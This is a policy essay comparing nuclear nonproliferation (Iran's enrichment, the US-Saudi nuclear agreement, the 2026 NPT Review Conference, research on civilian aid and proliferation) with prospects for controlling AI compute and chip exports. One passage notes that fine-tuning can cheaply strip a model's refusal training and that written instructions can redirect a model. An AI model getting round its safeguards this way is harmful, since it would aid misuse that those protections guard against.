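American officials have since stressed that Article IV does not mention enrichment, as Wendy Sherman, then the chief US negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in 2013. This is compatible with what Foster said, because a state can be free to enrich, in that no article forbids it, without anyone else being obliged to supply the equipment or refrain from opposing the plan. Most of the American position depends on that distinction. Iran holds that the freedom to enrich is part of the right, so pressure to give up enrichment violates the treaty.

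### Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement left this disagreement unresolved. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep only a small stockpile for 15 years, and it kept some of its centrifuges. After the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits and began enriching to 60 percent.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran said afterwards that it had stopped enriching uranium, but it still claimed the right to do so. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called enrichment an "inalienable right" in AFP's *Iran FM says agreed with US to hold next round of talks* (2026). A day later, in Reuters' *Iran Insists on Right to Enrichment, Ready for Confidence-Building* (2026), he ruled out "zero enrichment" and said Iran insisted on enrichment out of a desire for "independence and dignity" as well as for technical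 and economic reasons. Even a generous fuel guarantee would not satisfy that desire.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In May, Iran's mission to the United Nations argued that the law sets no limit on enrichment levels as long as the IAEA supervises the work (Gokmen, 2026, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

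The mission was right that the NPT contains no ceiling, but other law also applies. Beginning in 2006, the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Those orders lapsed under the 2015 deal, and in August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause that restored them a month later. Iran, Russia and China deny that the move was valid.

Iran also no longer meets its own condition about supervision. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that inspectors had had no access to the bombed sites since the June 2025 strikes. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. Just before the strikes, the IAEA put the stock at about 440 kg enriched to 60 percent, which contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235,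 or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has already done nearly all the separative work needed to make this stock weapons-grade.

The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance in September 2026, according to the joint Western statement in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. This complaint has some merit, because Iran had accepted inspections at its declared enrichment plants and those plants were attacked anyway. Still, inspectors need access most when nobody outside Iran knows where the uranium is.

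Inspectors still visit the power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel under the take-back arrangement. The contrast fits the case for supplying fuel while withholding enrichment, but the comparison is imperfect because the attackers left Bushehr undamaged.

In November 2026, several media outlets described a Qatari and Pakistani proposal to return to the 3.67 percent enrichment cap. Iran's foreign ministry denied having discussed any nuclear details, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Five days later, Foreign Minister Araghchi repeated that enriched uranium must not leave the country, The Times of Israel reported in *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026).

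### Saudi Arabia

While the United States was demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, it agreed to terms that might allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The agreement, signed in July 2026, requires a two-year study of whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable. According to *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), an Arms Control Association analysis that opposes the deal, the agreement could permit enrichment up to 20 percent.

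If the study favours enrichment, one option is for Americans to build and run the plant in Saudi Arabia, which would give the kingdom fuel without direct access to the technology. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that the United States could stop knowledge from leaking to Saudi officials, or secure the plant in a war. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a cooperation agreement. If the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will reportedly be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another partner.

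The agreement also does not require the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared plants. The two governments negotiated bilateral safeguards instead, but these cover only installations under the agreement, as AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains. They would not cover a plant that Saudi Arabia built separately. This matters more than usual because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said his country would build a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

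US Energy Secretary Chris Wright nonetheless claims the agreement has "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A better argument for the agreement is that Saudi Arabia had other suppliers. The kingdom has long said that it could work with China or Russia instead, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). American conditions would not apply to reactors bought from those countries.

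Countries that accepted stricter terms may now want to reopen them. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, and its agreement lets it ask for new talks if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state better terms. Taiwan made a similar promise, as Cleary recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*.

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. He has said that it depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the text does not include that condition. In early December, AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

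### The 2026 Review Conference

The dispute over Iran also dominated the NPT's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which every non-nuclear-weapon state has already promised under Article II. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to be singled out, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

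According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the drafters had by then also removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, an expression of concern about North Korea's weapons and a call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the arms treaty that expired in February. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the text forward. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

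That assessment may be too gloomy. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that these meetings should not focus on such issues. The parties did agree on arrangements for another review, due in 2031. But they last adopted a joint final document, an agreed statement of what the bargain requires of them, in 2010.

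### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

India and Iran are famous cases because things went wrong there, but most countries that received nuclear help never tried to build a bomb. Political scientists have used larger data sets to study whether such help affects proliferation on average.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers tend to regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

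His explanation is that civilian help makes a later weapons programme cheaper and more tempting. Staff who have learned to handle irradiated fuel for research can use the same skills in a weapons programme, so a leader who already has such staff will expect to succeed sooner.

The article drew four replies, published with Fuhrmann's response in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of the critics, Matthew Kroenig, had done his own statistical study, *Importing the Bomb* (2009). It examined what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, such as France gave Israel and China gave Pakistan. He found that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig's result supports controls on a few kinds of equipment and knowledge, whereas Fuhrmann's casts doubt on nuclear trade in general.

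In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid. The agency's technical cooperation programme gives developing countries training, equipment and advice, much of it for medicine and farming. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA may therefore have helped some of the weapons programmes its inspectors are supposed to catch.

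In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) studied the historical record of countries with nuclear energy programmes and reached a more reassuring conclusion, that the link to weapons is overstated. He accepts that such a programme gives a country more technical capacity, but he identifies two political effects that counteract this. Foreign governments watch the country more closely, so they are more likely to discover a secret weapons programme and put pressure on the country. The country also has more to lose from sanctions if it depends on foreign reactors and fuel.

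In the mid-1970s, South Korea had a secret weapons programme and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power reactors, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, which can cover a research reactor or a training course, while Miller looked at electricity programmes. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, CIRUS, so that case supports Fuhrmann's worry but is little evidence against Miller's finding. Pakistan had a Canadian power reactor before it had a bomb, but it made its first weapons material in centrifuges based on designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Agreements are also an imperfect measure of help, since governments sometimes sign one and then trade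 very little.

Selection effects are a harder problem, because suppliers do not hand out nuclear aid at random. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, another 2009 article based on the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country in the last group has a hostile state to worry about, and so may want a bomb whether or not anyone helps it build a reactor. A government that already wants a weapon also has reason to ask for civilian help, so causation can run backwards. Researchers can adjust for known threats and past conflicts, but they cannot observe a leader's private intentions.

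Researchers must also decide what counts as a weapons programme and when it began. They could date India's from 1964, when its government allowed preliminary work on an explosive, or from 1972, when Indira Gandhi approved the device. So few countries have started a programme that these choices can change a result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 countries started weapons programmes. Ten did so during 3,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year) after receiving help, and five during 4,500 country-years without it. The yearly rates are 0.33 percent with help and 0.11 percent without, so help appears to triple the risk. If a second researcher dates the start of three of the ten programmes to before the help arrived, the rates become 0.23 and 0.18 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

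Even the tripled risk in this example amounts to one new programme per 300 country-years, so nuclear help could raise the risk of proliferation even if most recipients never seek a weapon. The case for a large effect is most convincing where the help involves enrichment, reprocessing or a reactor well suited to making plutonium. For power reactors that run on imported fuel, the political effects Miller describes seem at least as important as the technical ones.

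### What developing countries received

Article IV promised developing countries help with nuclear energy, and the IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the most direct attempt to keep that promise. In the early 2020s, the programme's fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, or around €600,000 each. By comparison, a South Korean consortium's 2009 contract to build four reactors in the UAE was worth about $20 billion.

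The money for assistance comes from voluntary contributions, while members must pay an assessed share of the regular budget, which funds most safeguards. Developing countries have long complained about this difference. Their complaint is fair, because the Statute makes assistance and inspection both central duties of the agency, yet only inspection has secure funding.

A small budget can still pay for useful work in medicine and agriculture. In the 1990s, the agency helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads a cattle disease, from its main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation. The agency also helps countries set up radiotherapy for cancer. These projects bring a country hardly any closer to a nuclear weapon.

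Nuclear electricity, which Eisenhower had put first, reached far fewer countries. At the end of 2025, 31 countries had working power reactors, including 29 of the NPT's 191 parties. Most of the 31 are in Europe or North America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The table gives the dates for ten countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

| Country | First power reactor connected to the grid | Joined the NPT |
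|---|---|---|
| India | 1969 | Never |
| Pakistan | 1971 | Never |
| Argentina | 1974 | 1995 |
| South Korea | 1977 | 1975 |
| Brazil | 1982 | 1998 |
| South Africa | 1984 | 1991 |
| Mexico | 1989 | 1969 |
| China | 1991 | 1992 |
| Iran | 2011 | 1970 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 1995 |

India, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all bought their first power reactors from Western suppliers while they were outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran waited four decades after joining to get its first. So for much of the treaty's life, membership was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a reactor.

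The treaty is not to blame for all of this. Many poor countries had electricity grids too small for a large reactor, and few could borrow enough to build one. The World Bank has financed only one nuclear power station, in Italy, with a 1959 loan, and it kept its policy against nuclear lending until 2025. Article IV did not help with financing, since it obliges no one to lend.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full IAEA safeguards a general condition of supply, which gave states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty a reason to join. The group exempted India in 2008, ten years after India had openly tested nuclear weapons. In exchange, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards but kept the other eight and its weapons outside them.

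## Why compute is harder to separate than uranium

Suppliers kept most civilian nuclear programmes away from weapons by selling reactors and withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants. Many writers doubt that anything similar could work for AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast AI with the "sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programs". A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel. An AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate "mode" for the harmful work. A table in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise classes nuclear technology as "separable" and AI as "inseparable".

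The claim that civilian and military uses of compute are hard to separate holds up fairly well, but the claim that uranium's uses are easy to separate is overstated. Klyman and Piliero write that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose, yet some research reactors ran on high-enriched uranium, and Japan sent its spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The bigger difficulty is that a plant built to make reactor fuel can also make weapons material. Suppliers would have had little reason to withhold enrichment plants if the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were easy to separate.

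### Two ways of being dual-use

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a more careful account of what makes a dual-use technology hard to control. They started from a problem Vaynman had studied earlier with Andrew Coe, that states agreeing to limit a weapon need enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring can also show a rival where they are weak. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies this work to AI, describes the ideal check as one that reveals only whether a state is complying.

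Vaynman and Volpe argue that how close a real check can come to that ideal depends on two properties of the technology. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow the same path of development, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how fast someone could convert it between uses. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely.

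Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Inspecting a highly integrated technology closely reveals more beyond what the inspector came to check. For example, an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships will see other ships too.

The two properties combine into four predictions, which Vaynman and Volpe tested on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Some of these technologies changed character over time, so the test covers 29 episodes.

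| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects for an agreement. 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Modest prospects, because states limit what inspectors may see. 16 episodes, including warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, because states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | "Dead zone" for agreements. 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons |

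Long-range rockets show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space launchers had grown larger and still launched from well-known open sites. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

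Civilian and military satellites became harder to tell apart as the technology advanced. Early satellites did a few simple jobs, and American analysts could usually work out what each was for. Later spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to have the American Space Shuttle counted as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

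This comparison is the best evidence for the theory. The same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 but reached no agreement on satellites that year, so their general hostility cannot explain the difference. The wider data set is weaker support because Vaynman and Volpe coded it themselves and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of those, biotechnology, produced the Biological Weapons Convention, though its members have never had a good way to verify compliance.

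### Why states could open their nuclear plants

Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as one whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, and it scores poorly on all four of their tests. The same plants serve both purposes, and the two paths diverge only at the last stage, when engineers build the weapon. A 1963 US intelligence estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". A country can also convert its program to military use faster as it accumulates nuclear material.

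Inspectors can immediately measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they can't tell from a hall of centrifuges what its operators will make next month.

Nuclear technology also has a narrow range of uses, mainly deterrence for armed forces and electricity for the civilian economy. Its plants are usually isolated for safety reasons. An inspector who sees an entire enrichment plant learns a lot about a country's ability to make a bomb and very little about its tanks, aircraft or factories.

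West Germany's behaviour in 1967 fits this explanation. Its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but in private talks with the Americans they raised no wider military risk. They also saw a benefit in inspections, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Governments had to create the separation between civilian and military nuclear work, using inspectors, seals and refusals to sell. They could do this partly because they gave up little by opening nuclear plants to foreigners.

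### What the theory predicts for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from the outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that this access could expose secrets far outside the agreement's scope, and states would probably refuse it. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly concludes that arms control "for AI in general" is unlikely to succeed, which leaves open whether states could control some narrower part of it.

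As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour, since other states can see the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it. Klyman and Piliero also favour this approach, citing the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks and a Cold War agreement that restrained how American and Soviet ships manoeuvred near each other. Vaynman and Volpe admit that states can respond only after the damage is done, which may be acceptable for a stolen trade secret but much less so for an engineered epidemic.

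Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI is also an extrapolation, because the rules for their dataset exclude AI chips and probably much of AI. They left out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, as well as those that merely improve weapons or support armed forces, and the means of production. They had a good reason for this. Most of the excluded technologies would count as widely used and hard to distinguish, and no agreements limit them, but states had little to gain from limiting them in the first place. Including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. For the same reason, the lack of any past treaty on computer chips is weak evidence about whether one could work.

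The theory also doesn't fully fit chip sales because it concerns agreements, and a supplier can refuse to sell chips without anyone's agreement and without inspecting anything. But if the supplier wants to sell them for civilian use only, somebody has to check what the buyer does with them, and those checks may again reveal too little or too much.

### The same arithmetic for every purpose

Before a model can process a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers for the chip to multiply and add. Software also converts images, radar signals and protein sequences into numbers, and the chip processes them in much the same way, so the arithmetic does not show whether an image came from a hospital scanner or a spy satellite.

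By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because it also requires calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 6 × 10²⁴. Running it takes about 200 billion operations per token.

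Training and running large AI models place different demands on a data centre. During a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so engineers connect them with very fast links. A single copy of a finished model may need only a handful of chips. An outsider who knew how a data centre was wired could therefore make a reasonable guess about whether its owner meant to train large models there, but not about what the models were for.

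AI data centres would do worse than enrichment plants on Vaynman and Volpe's tests. Civilian and military uses run on identical chips, and an army and a bank can rent them from the same cloud company. A state would need months to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb components, while a data centre operator can switch from a civilian job to a military one in minutes.

A finished model is also easy to redirect. A user can often do this with written instructions, for example by asking a model that summarises medical records to summarise intercepted messages instead. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples. Fine-tuning the model above on 10 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the original training. By comparison, a country that already has reactor fuel must still do about a quarter of the total separative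 work needed to reach weapons grade.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Like the denaturing of uranium, this protection can be removed. Reversing denaturing requires an isotope separation plant, but Klyman and Piliero note that fine-tuning can strip a model's safeguards easily and cheaply.

If a model learned very little virology in training, no instruction will make it an expert, and teaching it the subject might take far more than 10 million tokens. A provider that keeps the weights can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

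### No weapons-grade model

Negotiators could conveniently draw a line at a level of uranium enrichment, because enrichment is a single number and physics connects it to whether a bomb will work. Hatz and her co-author argue that without an equivalent of "weapons-grade" for AI, a bargain like Atoms for Peace is hard to strike.

One proposed substitute is the "if-then commitment". Developers continue their work unless an evaluation shows that a model has reached a capability everyone agreed in advance to treat as a trigger, and then the agreed restrictions apply. A trigger might be the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

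This would aim controls at the danger itself, but it would replace a physical measurement with a test that experts may dispute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on measurements that experts can check independently against objective standards. Researchers have no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Methods for inferring a model's intentions from its internal workings are not yet mature enough to convince the whole field, let alone a suspicious government.

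A capability trigger also would not separate civilian from military use. The model that knows most about pathogens may be the one that vaccine researchers most want. By contrast, uranium enriched to 90 percent has few legitimate customers, and a supplier can refuse to sell it without harming anyone's electricity supply.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear weapons and AI benefit states in different ways. Even a crude, old atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, so a state either has this advantage or lacks it. AI becomes more useful as it improves, as aircraft did. They allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting lead, but call the idea unproven. If they are right about present systems, any threshold for AI will be somewhat arbitrary, with useful military tools below it and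 valuable civilian ones above it.

### Can anyone withhold compute?

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They think enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition but no input to AI does.

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium. Horowitz and Kahn accept that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, that it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that Nvidia dominates chip design. But they expect this concentration to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Trained models, by contrast, are software, and companies often have a commercial interest in spreading them widely.

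Uranium and compute differ less than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They describe nuclear technology as dependent on scarce raw materials, but many countries have uranium in the ground. Most of them lacked the equipment to enrich it. Centrifuges, like chips, are manufactured goods whose designs can leak, as centrifuge designs did to Pakistan. Nuclear suppliers never had perfect control, but the delay and expense they imposed were still useful.

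Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge makes the fullest case that compute is controllable in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He concedes that a trained model is intangible but says that making a leading one requires an enormous facility. By his figures, OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-2. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of top chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses, so the site would be hard to hide.

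Belfield also finds the chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The relevant chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could avoid affecting ordinary electronics. Chips also soon become outdated, so a country cannot protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

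He compares a training run to enrichment. Both put a scarce input through a long, costly industrial process that inspectors can watch even if the product is easy to hide. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise proposes to regulate AI "from the ground up" through its specialised chips (CNAS 2024).

The 43 works in Hatz's review divide along similar lines. Verification is a recurring concern in those that propose international institutions or treaties. Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to a scale that states have handled before if they concentrate on chips and start preparing early. Hickey concludes from a 1987 missile treaty that engineers should deliberately make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. The history of rockets gives that idea some support because missiles and space launchers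 did diverge, though they did so because they had different jobs, not to help inspectors.

Hatz found the works on domestic safety regulation more optimistic. Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict this, since a government that inspects its own companies is not exposing them to a rival.

### Counting chips without knowing their purpose

Belfield's argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody can withhold compute, but it helps much less with telling civilian use from military use. An inspector might establish that a data centre spent 10²⁶ operations on a training run without knowing whether the customer was a drug company or an air force. Belfield mostly avoids this problem by having regulators examine very large training runs, whatever their purpose, and leave smaller ones alone.

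The Acheson-Lilienthal report is a precedent for regulating activities regardless of their purpose, but it had a physical basis for calling some of them safe. A small training run, by contrast, is only less likely than a large one to produce something dangerous.

Size also helps with disclosure. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which would protect the secrets of every other customer in the data centre. That protection matters for a technology as widely used as AI, but it also means the auditor could not tell military work from civilian work. Telling them apart would require access to the data or the model, which Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

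As Hatz notes, chips are also harder to find than nuclear material in that they are not radioactive. This hardly matters for a 5-gigawatt site, but it matters more for a few thousand chips in an ordinary building.

### When less compute is enough

Belfield says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if developers found much better algorithms or learned to train models across many separate sites. Distributed training would let a developer split a conspicuous training run across several data centres that attract little notice. Better algorithms are a more general problem, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

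Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to train a model with a given capability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years, and faster chips would reduce the cost further. By contrast, a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium always takes the same amount of separative work for given feed and tails assays, whatever the technology. Centrifuges cut the electricity needed for each unit of that work, which made plants cheaper and easier to hide. Nuclear controls had to adapt to these better machines, but the amount of work required never fell.

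How much this damages compute controls depends on their purpose. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can keep raising the threshold so that it always covers the largest runs, as Belfield intends. But a rising threshold won't keep a particular capability, such as help with making a pathogen, away from everyone who might misuse it, because the capability needs less compute each year and eventually falls below any limit that doesn't also restrict ordinary business. Klyman and Piliero observe that many models only one generation behind the leading ones are free to download. Horowitz and Kahn add that such models may be good enough for most business applications, most crime and the core functions of an army.

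A limit on training compute also does not cover the compute used to run models, which is growing and probably already makes up most of the world's AI compute. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier would use as much compute to process 30 trillion tokens as it took to train, and a popular service might process that many in weeks. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question instead of 500 uses 20 times the compute, often with better results.

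Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control. Alongside training thresholds, the United States and its partners would restrict which queries customers may run and at what scale, and who may use leading systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it harder to get around all of these than one or two. But the controls depend on allies applying the same rules, and they offer little protection once a capable model's weights are public.

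A country that has a model's weights still needs chips to run it, so chip suppliers gain leverage as running models takes more computation. But restricting chips mainly hurts civilians. A government with 1,000 chips that each sustain 300 trillion operations a second would need about 230 days to train the example model. The same chips could run the model on up to 130 billion tokens a day, roughly the text of a million books, which would meet much of an intelligence agency's needs. If 100 million citizens each used 10,000 tokens a day, the country would need nearly 8,000 chips. A government short of chips can supply its armed forces first and leave hospitals and businesses to share what remains. Limits on uranium enrichment instead restrict weapons more than civilian power, because a reactor runs well on fuel that is useless in a bomb.

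## How US export rules have drawn the line for AI chips

A chip does the same arithmetic for a hospital as for an air force, so regulators cannot separate civilian from military use by examining the product. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use goods, has mostly based its rules on facts that an exporter can check. It began in 2022 with the performance of each chip. Later rules limited how many chips a country could import and which companies could buy them. In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to companies that rent computing power abroad and exempted one civilian use by name.

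The aims of the rules have stayed fairly constant. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), advanced chips help states develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. The agency also wrote that it did not want to "unduly interfere with commercial trade".

### A limit on each chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

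TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 15,832 TPP in the table in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Multiplying by bit length keeps the comparison fair, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

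The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, slowing the links to 400 gigabytes a second but keeping the same calculating speed on AI work as the A100 and H100. Slower links hamper training one model across thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

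In October 2023 BIS replaced link speed with performance density as a test for controlled chips, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. Without such a test, a maker could avoid the limits by selling several small, efficient chips in place of one large one. Some chips below the new limits fell into a "gray zone", where exporters had to notify BIS before shipping. The new rules also extended licensing requirements to more than 40 countries, partly to catch chips being sent to China through other countries.

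Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. The lower tier of the 2023 limits started at 2,400 TPP for a chip with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 TPP for a chip with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, so it fell narrowly outside both limits. It also has faster memory than the H100. The speed of running a model often depends on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory, which TPP does not measure. The US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them.

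A performance limit leaves phones, laptops and most other consumer electronics unrestricted. BIS also allowed exports of some more powerful chips that are not for data centres. By 2024 exporters could send these to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, and to a group of less restricted countries without notice, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). However, a buyer can still physically install a gaming card in a server.

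The buyer's purpose made little difference for chips above the limit, such as the H100. BIS normally refused licences to export them to China, whether the buyer was a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

The limit also works less well than an enrichment limit because buyers can combine weaker chips. No amount of 4 percent enriched uranium will make a bomb unless someone enriches it further, while seven H20s have slightly more total processing performance than one H100. The seven H20s cost more to buy, power and connect than the H100, so the limit slows the buyer down, but a government that wants the computing power badly enough can pay the difference.

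### Selling better chips to China, with conditions

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory, is well below both limits. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20.

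Several of the rule's many conditions, set out in the Federal Register, protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States, and its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers. An independent tester in the United States must examine the chips before export. The chips may not be sold to prohibited military users or for prohibited military purposes, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

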